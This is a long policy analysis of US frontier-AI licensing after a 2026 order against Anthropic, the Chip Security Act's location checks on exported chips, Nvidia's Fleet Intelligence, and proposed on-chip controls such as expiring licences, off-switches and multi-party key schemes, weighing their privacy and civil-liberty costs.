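| Source of the power | Export law, read in a new way | A new act of Congress |
| Standard the model must meet | None published | Published in advance |
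| When the decision comes | Three days after release | Before release |
| How long it lasts | "Until further notice" | The agency must decide by a fixed date |
| How a company can challenge it | Negotiate, or bring an ordinary lawsuit | Prompt review by a judge |

A published standard could not include every detail, since a full list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them. Congress could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a refusal and keep the test questions secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) proposes using a compute threshold or a classified assessment only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities. A compute threshold alone would miss later training that uses little compute but makes a model more capable.

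American law would probably permit a licence of this kind. Mark and Scher compare it to the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise rules this important. They worry most about speed. If a frontier model leads for only two months, a 30-day review would take up half that time, and a review as slow as those for medicines would outlast the lead. A short deadline would help only if the law also specified what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would protect developers better than automatic refusal, but would be riskier for everyone else.

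Free speech is a smaller obstacle to licensing than EFF's slogan suggests, though the law is unsettled. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a licence with proper procedural safeguards even if it restricted speech. They think classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and would build free-speech protections into any licence either way. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models at the federal level.

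The events of June are therefore better evidence against improvised power than against licensing in general. Most of what the critics complain about, including the missing explanation and the lack of a deadline, happened because there was no statute. But a statute would not remove the danger of abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had argued before the Anthropic case that any regulatory choke point becomes a political tool for whoever controls it later. A future administration could appoint loyal examiners or interpret a vague standard harshly, and a company that needs further approvals has good reason not to challenge a decision in court.

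A licence could also make abuse harder to notice. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, its users knew what they had lost, and protests followed within days. If an agency quietly refused permission before release, the model would have no users to complain. Publishing every refusal, with reasons, would partly solve this, although officials would surely want to keep some reasons secret.

Congress could limit the executive without requiring developers to get permission for every release. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. These limits would apply whatever law the president relied on, including to orders against open-weight models. The proposal addresses Londoño's concern more directly than a general licence would, and it leaves developers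 free to publish unless the government can justify stopping them. But a restriction imposed after release comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January, when any bills left over from the old one lapse. The Center for American Progress had described two such bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a proper process, and had said the subject should top the new Congress's agenda if the old one did nothing. In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company has learned from its own losses what happens without a statute, but it can afford tests that a newcomer might not be able to, so legislators should also consult small developers before they copy its draft.

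## Location checks on exported AI chips

The export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic normally applies to goods, such as the advanced AI chips whose sale to China it restricts. An exporter has to state where the chips are going and who will use them, but officials have few ways to find out what happens afterwards. If a buyer in Malaysia sends the chips on to China, the paperwork still shows Malaysia. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

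The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up where they should not be. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, told a hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". A civil libertarian can fairly ask what else the tag would record, since the government would be tracking computers after they were sold.

### From a 2025 bill to the annual defence bill

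Members of Congress introduced the act in May 2025 as H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes a move in July to add it to the bill along with two other export measures.

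The bill gained urgency in November. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, news reports revealed that Huang had been in a relationship with a technology executive whom American officials believe to be a Chinese spy, and whose former employer is under investigation for smuggling chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that negotiators expected to release the defence bill's text within days. On December 4 the act was therefore close to passing but not yet law.

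The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an edited draft from July 2025, shows some of the bill's older language beside its replacement. The older language gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. It also told the department to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and to study ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally. Neither study appears in the amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the defence bill on June 28, 2026 (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Dropping the workload study is a real concession on privacy, because workload verification would have come close to content-level monitoring.

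Huizenga's amendment is a useful guide to what the final law may contain, though negotiators may have altered it since.

| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Require location checks within a year | Study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a rule within a year |
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
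| Accepted methods | On-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, location signals, or another method the department trusts | Much the same, but the department can also accept certification from other companies it considers reliable |
| Who supplies details for the government's record | Companies with an export licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping the exported chips |

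The method used to check location matters for privacy. An auditor who visits a data centre and counts the chips needs no signal from them. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad could certify that every chip is still there. But the department decides which methods are acceptable, and may demand different ones in different regions or from different companies. It could require location signals from a firm in a country with a smuggling problem but accept a certificate from Microsoft.

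Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which could give an operator time to move incriminating equipment before the auditor arrives. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, wants random or short-notice inspections like those at nuclear sites. Surprise visits would inconvenience operators more, but an auditor counting chips would learn no more about the people using them than during a scheduled visit.

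### How a delay can show where a chip is not

The bill also accepts "ping-based location verification", which relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A check would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted server in a known place, which the bill calls a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
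3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed the number, and stops the clock.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to reach the chip and return, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Part of the route might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, a 3-millisecond reply means the chip is within 450 km.

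The method can clear an owner of suspicion, but it can't prove smuggling, because a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds may come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore behind a congested connection.

The time limit for a reply depends on what is near the server. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server there in 3 milliseconds could still be in southern China. To rule China out, the reply would have to arrive in under 1.4 milliseconds, or under 1 millisecond if the signal might have travelled at the full speed of light. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be in the area where all their ranges overlap.

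Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of the method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of delay, and a chip could take that long just to sign the number. The method therefore can't reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city. This hardly matters for export control, which usually depends on which country the chip is in, and it offers some reassurance to anyone worried about precise tracking.

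Location checks have more serious limits as a security measure. A fast reply shows that the chip's secret key is nearby, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of that key. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A chip that is never connected to the internet can't reply. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip that really is in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting it. The November rule on overseas data centres addresses that gap through investigations of customers, which intrude on them much more than locating the hardware does.

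### Whether it can be built

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

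Foster's account would be thin evidence on its own, because Foster wants the bill to pass and admits that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm the account, but its conduct supports it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

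It is hard to call location checks infeasible when the largest chip designer is making them a condition of doing business, but the trade association may still be right about parts of the problem. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports used by Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips already abroad may therefore need audits instead. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. A tool that reliably reports the location of honest customers' chips could still fail against the determined smugglers the law is meant to stop.

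The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit, raises a separate security objection, warning that compulsory tracking features could introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips. The worry is reasonable, because any function that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. The risk would be most serious for a hospital or bank that deliberately keeps its machines off the internet and would have to connect them for the checks. Audits would avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep them in the law as an equal option.

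Huizenga's amendment addresses the risk, but in an odd order. The first mechanisms are due within one year of the law passing, while a specific analysis of new vulnerabilities is due after two years and covers only later, "enhanced" mechanisms. For the first mechanisms, the department has to consult security and privacy experts and follow good practice, but it has no explicit duty to study what the checks might break. The amendment's cybersecurity wording is also weaker than that of the July 2025 draft. The draft would not direct the department to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's security, whereas the amendment refers only to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

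The bill's supporters include the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Firms that sell tracking technology would gain customers from a mandate, so their claims that it works deserve as much caution as the chipmakers' doubts.

The best argument in favour is that location checks might replace cruder restrictions. If officials can't tell which buyers in a country are honest, they may require a licence for every buyer there or block chip exports there entirely. The July 2025 draft expressed hope that checks would lead to "streamlined and larger shipments", and Huizenga's amendment would have the department recommend more flexible export rules for chips with them. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, who complained that the November rule risked "vilifying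 an entire region". Rudometkin's customers had already passed background checks and now faced another layer of compliance. Rudometkin said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. But the amendment only provides for recommendations, so foreign buyers could end up with both the location checks and all the old restrictions.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It is free and open source, so outsiders can inspect the code for hidden functions. According to Martin, customers can use it to see all their chips on one display, monitor the machines' health and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains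 that the software estimates location from communication delays and from telemetry, the technical readings that servers produce as they run.

A chip's health and performance data deserve more attention from privacy advocates than its location does. The data do not include a customer's prompts or files. But if Fleet Intelligence keeps a detailed history of how heavily each chip was used, an auditor might learn roughly what kind of job a customer was running, as a cloud company can from its billing records, even though the audit was meant to detect smuggling.

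Nvidia could easily reduce this risk by separating the location report from the rest and letting auditors see only that report. In its announcement, Nvidia does not say whether the government will receive data outside audits, as Voltgrid News notes. It also does not give a start date or explain what happens to a company that refuses. Because Nvidia is imposing the requirement on its own customers, Congress has set no limits on what the tool may collect or how long anyone may keep it. A foreign cloud company that dislikes the terms can look for another supplier, but that is a poor remedy because Nvidia dominates the market.

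### What the government's record would contain

Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of the covered chips, including "the location and current end-user of each such product", so the government could track chips down to the individual customer. The government would hold this record itself, whereas under the scheme Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies, sellers would have kept most of the files.

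The amendment does not define "end-user". In ordinary export practice, the term means the business that receives the chip and uses it, so the record would probably list a data-centre company and not the people who rent from it. If the department interpreted the term to include renters, it would have a central list of foreign cloud customers. Congress could prevent that by adding a one-sentence definition.

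The checks don't show what a chip computes. A landmark server identifies which chip answered and measures how long it took, and an auditor sees only a row of machines. However, the first study required by the amendment must look for ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed". A person can access a chip from another continent without moving it, so detecting illegal access requires examining who the users are. The mandatory rule covers only diversion, but the later enhancements may also deal with unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation". The department would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality risks when it designs those enhancements, which is helpful but leaves it wide discretion.

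The record also contains more than the act's main purpose requires. The department could find out whether a chip has gone to China without holding its exact location. It could leave that data with the companies and ask for reports only on chips that fail a check. Huizenga's amendment allows for such reports and, separately, for the full record. With only the reports, the department would catch nearly as much smuggling, though investigators would find it harder to trace a seized chip's history.

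Failures would need careful handling because slow replies are common. If the system checked 100,000 chips daily and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, such as a broken connection, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. The amendment gives owners a "reasonable time" to repair or verify the mechanism before they have to report a failure. This will matter a great deal to small companies that lack the resources to argue with a foreign government.

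Outsiders would have trouble checking how officials use the record. The amendment doesn't set a date for deleting entries or bar officials from sharing them with other agencies. It also borrows two provisions from the 2018 export-control law. One keeps much of what companies submit confidential, and the other exempts the department's decisions from most of the general statute used to challenge federal agencies in court. The amendment does, however, require public consultation on the new rule.

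### Gaming cards and computers at home

The amendment would not apply to a gaming card in someone's home. It covers products in certain export categories, along with "functionally equivalent" ones, but excludes anything "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also exempts ordinary processors. Without the data-center exclusion, the amendment would cover some gaming cards. Since 2023 the export categories have included Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card powerful enough to need a licence for sale to China.

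The July 2025 draft allowed the Commerce Secretary to limit the definition to data-centre products. The June 2026 amendment requires the Secretary to do so, which strengthens the protection for individuals.

The act also applies no requirement to chips inside the United States. An American student could own a data-centre chip without telling anyone, but a researcher in Nairobi who bought one second-hand might be named in the record as its current end-user, because the act extends to transfers within a foreign country. Few private individuals own such chips, which cost as much as a car. But a civil libertarian who believes everyone has a right to privacy will not be satisfied by a rule that exempts Americans.

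The "designed or marketed" test is slightly awkward. If a company sells the same card for workstations and data centres, the rule could cover some individual buyers abroad, depending on how the department interprets the company's advertising.

### The clause against kill switches

The amendment provides that it should not be read "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause has been in the bill since the July 2025 draft. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to want such a clause. In 2025, after China questioned the company about backdoors in its chips, it insisted there were none.

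The line about kill switches protects owners less than it first appears to. It means only that Congress is not directing the Commerce Department to require them, and leaves open whether the department could do so on its own initiative. Another line preserves all the department's other powers under export law. After the June order against Anthropic, civil libertarians have good reason to want a plain prohibition. Congress could replace "direct" with "authorize" and add that no other export power may be used to require kill switches.

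Under a similar clause, the act does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This keeps the first checks in software, which is cheaper and can work on some chips already sold. Software is also easier to change later. The update system that adds a location check could in principle deliver other functions, so an owner has to trust whoever controls the updates.

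The act does not require a chip to stop working when it fails a check. The company may have to report the failure, and an investigator may follow up. A false alarm would therefore inconvenience an honest data centre but would not shut down its customers.

### Where the pressure to widen would come from

Smugglers will look for whatever the rule exempts, and its two main exemptions also protect individuals. If smugglers turn to gaming cards, which can run many AI models, officials will want the rule to cover the fastest of them. If smugglers buy chips inside the United States and secretly ship them abroad, officials will want checks to start at the first sale, even when the buyer is an American who never intends to export anything. Neither change would be unreasonable from an investigator's point of view, but the second would extend the record to people the amendment does not now cover.

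Congress would have to vote openly to do either, since both exemptions are in the text. But two years after the law passes, and annually for three years after that, the department must consider whether to strengthen the mechanisms, and it may then require the stronger ones without a new vote. This lets officials replace a method that smugglers have defeated, which they couldn't do if the statute fixed the list of methods. It also means the checks could collect more kinds of information even if the list of covered chips stays the same. Congress could let the department improve the checks' accuracy and security, but require a new law before they record anything beyond a chip's identity and location.

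## Chips that can report on, limit or disable their own use

The latest version of the Chip Security Act drops an earlier plan to study "workload verification", but researchers have been developing the idea for years. They have designed chips that would count their own computations, prove to an inspector what they had run, or stop working unless an authority kept renewing a licence. Ansari describes 20 measures of this kind, from billing records to off-switches, and rates how close each is to use. The ratings are one academic's assessment of published work, so they would not reflect any progress chip companies have kept secret.

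| Mechanism | What it reveals | Who could stop the chip | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counter | How much the chip computed | Nobody, unless someone adds a cap | Basic counters exist, but tamper-resistant ones need research |
| Signed log | How much computation, and possibly which data, went into a model | Nobody | Needs research |
| Workload classification | What kind of job ran | The cloud company, as now | Deployable now where customers cooperate |
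| Limit on linking chips | Which chips work together | Whoever approves the groups could prevent large jobs, but not small ones | Speculative inside chips, nearer for limits on a data centre's other equipment |
| Expiring licence | Which chips are in use | Whoever issues the licences | Needs research |

For the entries near the bottom of the table, control is a bigger worry than surveillance. An expiring licence exposes much less about a user than a signed log can, but unlike the log, it lets an official stop the work.

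### How the mechanisms work

Nvidia's H100 already tracks its operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. The counters that do this are meant for finding faults. They are accessible through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, so an owner with something to hide might well falsify the readings. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a trustworthy version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

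An inspector could not tell from one chip's total computation whether anyone had crossed a compute threshold, because a hundred customers may have used the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", that handles everything going in and out. This processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up a model's receipts, back to the random numbers from which training started, would give the total for that model.

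The receipts could also hold a hash of the training data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash, but anyone who already has a copy can compute the same hash and look for a match. A government could therefore use the receipts to find out who had trained a model on a banned book, unless the designers mixed a secret random value into each hash.

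Software can also guess what kind of job a group of chips is running from their power use, network traffic and memory activity. In tests that Ansari cites, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even so, if 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 customers were training large models and the software was wrong about 5% of them and 5% of the rest, it would correctly flag 95 customers and wrongly flag 495. Researchers also have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

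Limiting how chips connect to each other would not require inspecting anyone's work. Since frontier training depends on fast connections between chips, a designer could allow them only within an approved group. One proposal would hold traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte a second, while Nvidia's links between H100s carry up to 900. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections, which could both verify and limit which chips work together. A customer with a small group of chips could then run whatever they liked. But this kind of limit becomes less useful every year as engineers learn to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

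The most forceful mechanism is an expiring licence. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), each licence is a small signed file that lets one specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. When they run out, the chip halts until it gets another file. Ansari describes a variant that would slow the chip to 1% of its normal performance. It resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence, so part of the technique is already on the market.

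These designs require regular permission to continue because an owner could block a message telling a chip to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of "security blocks" in each chip, each controlling an essential function. Every block generates a random number and keeps working only if it receives a licence signed for that number. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A smuggler would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip.

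The same design could cause trouble for honest owners. A block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Licences lasting several days would keep a hospital's data centre running through an internet outage, but not through a power cut followed by an internet outage. Petrie suggests delivering licences by satellite link or by hand in such emergencies. The 2024 firmware design is less vulnerable to this problem because a chip could store several unused licences in memory that survives a power cut.

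Ansari finds that the mechanisms with the strongest powers to verify and enforce also raise the most severe political objections, and that better engineering alone can't resolve them. A chip that requires permission to unlock restricts its lawful owner as well as a hostile government.

### Ball's objection and the Clipper chip

Dean Ball, who criticized secret licensing rules in 2026, had examined chip controls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He considers a chip that checks its own computations for misuse of a model. He sees one advantage in that it would free developers of open-weight models from any obligation to monitor use, which they cannot do anyway. But he concludes that it would be at least a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch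 all AI computing on those chips.

The surveillance objection applies to the chip Ball describes, which has to inspect the content of people's work. It is much less convincing against a simple counter or a limit on linking chips. FlexHEG falls in between because its guarantee processor can access everything that passes through it, but the firmware determines what the processor reports.

The objection about vulnerability applies more widely, and Ball has a good precedent for it. American law requires phone companies to build in a way for police to tap calls, and in 2024 news reports linked China to a hack of these wiretap systems. Ball says the legal requirement at least partly enabled the hack. An off-switch would create a different weakness, because, as Petrie acknowledges, destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places makes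 this less likely but gives thieves more places to steal them from, and anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences.

Ball also expects such a mechanism to push some AI use into an underground market, since sophisticated models already run on home computers. This argument is persuasive about running models but less so about training frontier models, which would take thousands of data-centre chips. But old chips without controls would stay in use for years after the new ones appeared, and would probably rise in value, giving smugglers another product to sell.

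Opponents of built-in controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators listen in. Each chip had its own key, split between two federal agencies that would release their halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the scheme. With each call the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that block against forgery. The checksum had just 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep generating false blocks until one passed. The caller would then have strong encryption that the government couldn't tap. Few people outside government bought phones with the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

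Clipper failed partly because nobody had to buy it. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so customers have less choice and a bad design could last longer. Clipper's split key is also a warning, because the two agencies that held the halves answered to the president and might have offered little resistance. One was the Commerce Department's standards institute and the other was an office in the Treasury.

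### The 2025 dispute over kill switches

Fear of a hidden switch in AI chips became a diplomatic problem in 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* recounts that a US lawmaker had proposed requiring location checks on AI chips and restrictions on starting them up. In late July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese data centres to comply with American export limits. The regulator alleged that the H20 had a backdoor and demanded documents about it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

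Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on August 5 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's chips had no such features and never should, and compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He directed the denial at Beijing and, in response to the proposals from Washington, argued that a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors."

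Both sides had commercial motives, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and the Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Reber's security argument is still sound, because a single control that can disable every chip is an obvious target, but he overstates the danger. He lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the devices that use Nvidia's products, while researchers mostly propose controls for data-centre chips. He also accepts monitoring software that customers choose to use. The distinction between voluntary and required monitoring became less clear in November 2026, when Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence for many foreign cloud companies.

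Foreign customers can worry about an official off switch even if they don't suspect a secret one. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Control over chip licences would extend that kind of power to every model a customer runs, including open-weight ones. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the producing states, chiefly the United States, so much leverage. Ball adds that on-chip controls would give rival countries another reason to develop their own chips, which American rules would not cover.

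Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan under which either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in data centres, though it says the technology might not be ready in time. The essay is right that this would not require monitoring the public, since a government could halt a chip without knowing who was using it. But a company in Brazil, for example, would then depend on the goodwill of two foreign governments instead of one.

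### Proofs that disclose only whether a limit was kept

The most appealing answer to the privacy objection is a proof that discloses very little. A FlexHEG system could combine its receipts internally and issue a signed statement that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The inspector would not learn the exact number, the model's design or its data. An owner could also prove that a group of chips had done no AI work in a particular month.

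How private this is depends on how many questions an inspector may ask. If a model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, an inspector could ask whether the figure was above the middle of the range, then above the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Eight yes-or-no answers would give the figure to within about 1%. A law could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance.

The H100 chip can already run work in an encrypted environment and prove which software it is using. Researchers have also built a prototype for testing a model without showing the model to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that such systems did not yet work across many graphics chips at once, as frontier training would require. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, an Intel technology that creates a similar encrypted environment. Zero-knowledge proofs,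 which prove a statement without revealing anything else, are still too inefficient for frontier training runs.

Petrie and colleagues argue that a system limited to proofs would give states no new coercive power. But once customers can easily prove that they did not train a large model, a government can demand the proof from everyone and treat a refusal as suspicious. The proofs also leave out the user's intent, which may be what an investigator most wants to know. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip used to search for software flaws can't detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them, so an official who cares about the difference will still want to know who the user is.

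Publishing the design would let outsiders look for hidden functions, but somebody also has to check that the factory built what the design shows. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. This should expose a hidden switch present in every chip, but would probably miss a switch added to only a few selected chips. If a saboteur altered one chip in 1,000, an inspector who examined 100 would find nothing about 90% of the time.

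An open design doesn't limit what people use it for either. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless implementation could let governments increase surveillance. But they also suggest that chip companies could use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who link gaming cards together for AI training. Mechanisms built for safety would then help Nvidia make these customers buy more expensive chips.

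### Splitting the key among three parties

Dividing the power to issue licences is meant to prevent any one government from abusing it. Suppose an American agency, a Chinese agency and an international body each hold a key, and every chip in a data centre needs a new licence each week. How well this prevents abuse depends on how many of the three must sign a licence, and on whether the same number of signatures is enough to change the firmware.

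| Signatures needed | Refusals that would halt the chips | Parties that could force through a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| All three | One | Three |
| Any two | Two | Two |
| Any one | Three | One |

If all three parties must sign, any one of them can halt the data centre's chips within a week by not signing. If two signatures are enough, a single refusal has no effect. The chips cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from a cyberattack on the agency that was supposed to sign. Ansari lists how to choose the parties and how to handle an unresponsive one as open questions, and says nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control.

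The key-holders would find it harder to stop one customer who rents chips than one who owns them. The licences apply to specific chips, and a cloud company can move its customers from one chip to another, so the key-holders would need the company's records and cooperation. The company could also close the customer's account itself, without any key. If the customer owns the chips, officials could find them in a register like the one the Chip Security Act would allow.

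Requiring only two of the three signatures makes wrongful shutdowns much less likely. If each party independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one would refuse, but a 0.7% chance that two or more would. Real parties would not be fully independent, since Washington might pressure both its own agency and the international body. Two captured parties could also push through a harmful firmware change.

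A compromise that required two signatures to renew a licence and three to change the firmware would conflict with Petrie and colleagues' suggestion that FlexHEG chips should stop working unless they regularly install a firmware update, perhaps every three months. Any party that could veto updates could then stop the chips from working. The system could let chips keep running old firmware when the parties disagree, but that would leave known security flaws unrepaired.

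### Buterin's all-or-none approval

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a way to limit AI hardware without letting the key-holders single anyone out. According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed weekly signatures from three major international bodies, including one non-military body. The signatures would not name any device, so approving one machine would approve them all. In an emergency, the signers could withhold their signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Bitcoinist reports that Buterin would support this only if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough.

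In the three-party example, this would prevent the key-holders from halting one customer's or one data centre's chips without halting everyone's, including their own governments'. An official who wanted to punish a newspaper would have to shut down banks and hospitals too. Buterin also suggests that the hardware could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Anyone could then copy the signatures, so in principle a government couldn't disable a dissident group's machines by cutting their internet connection. It could still seize the machines or cut off their electricity.

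This protection reduces safety, because the signers could not stop an individual company that was breaking the rules. They might also hesitate too long before shutting down most of the world's AI. Since every signature is necessary, any one body could threaten to withhold its signature unless it received concessions.

Buterin thinks the inconvenience of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. That is a weak barrier, since most phones and laptops already go online every day.

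Other proposals leave the authorities much more discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let a national regulator or treaty body approve or deny renewals based on current risks, compliance with safety rules or "legal status", which could be read broadly. Petrie and colleagues recognise the danger of licences that can target one person. They suggest a baseline of uses that would stay permitted even without a licence, and compare it to a "bill of rights". It could include any work on a small group of chips, along with running particular models that authorities had approved as safe. The exemption for small groups of chips is better for civil liberties, because nobody has to decide which models people may run.

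### What a firmware change would undo

The basic tools for these systems, such as digital signatures and performance counters, are well established, but the complete systems exist only as designs. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG guarantee processor, or tested either against physical attack.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that the guarantee processor should accept updates only if the required parties authorise them. If a later government controlled enough of those parties, or persuaded them to agree, it could remove several protections:

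- **Limited proofs.** The guarantee processor can already read what goes in and out of the chip, so new firmware could make it report everything instead of a yes or no.
- **All-or-none approval.** If firmware checks the signatures, an update could add a list of chips that must stop even when the signatures are valid.
- **Exemptions for small users.** An update could lower the number of chips that people may link without a licence, unless the exemption is part of a baseline that nobody can change.

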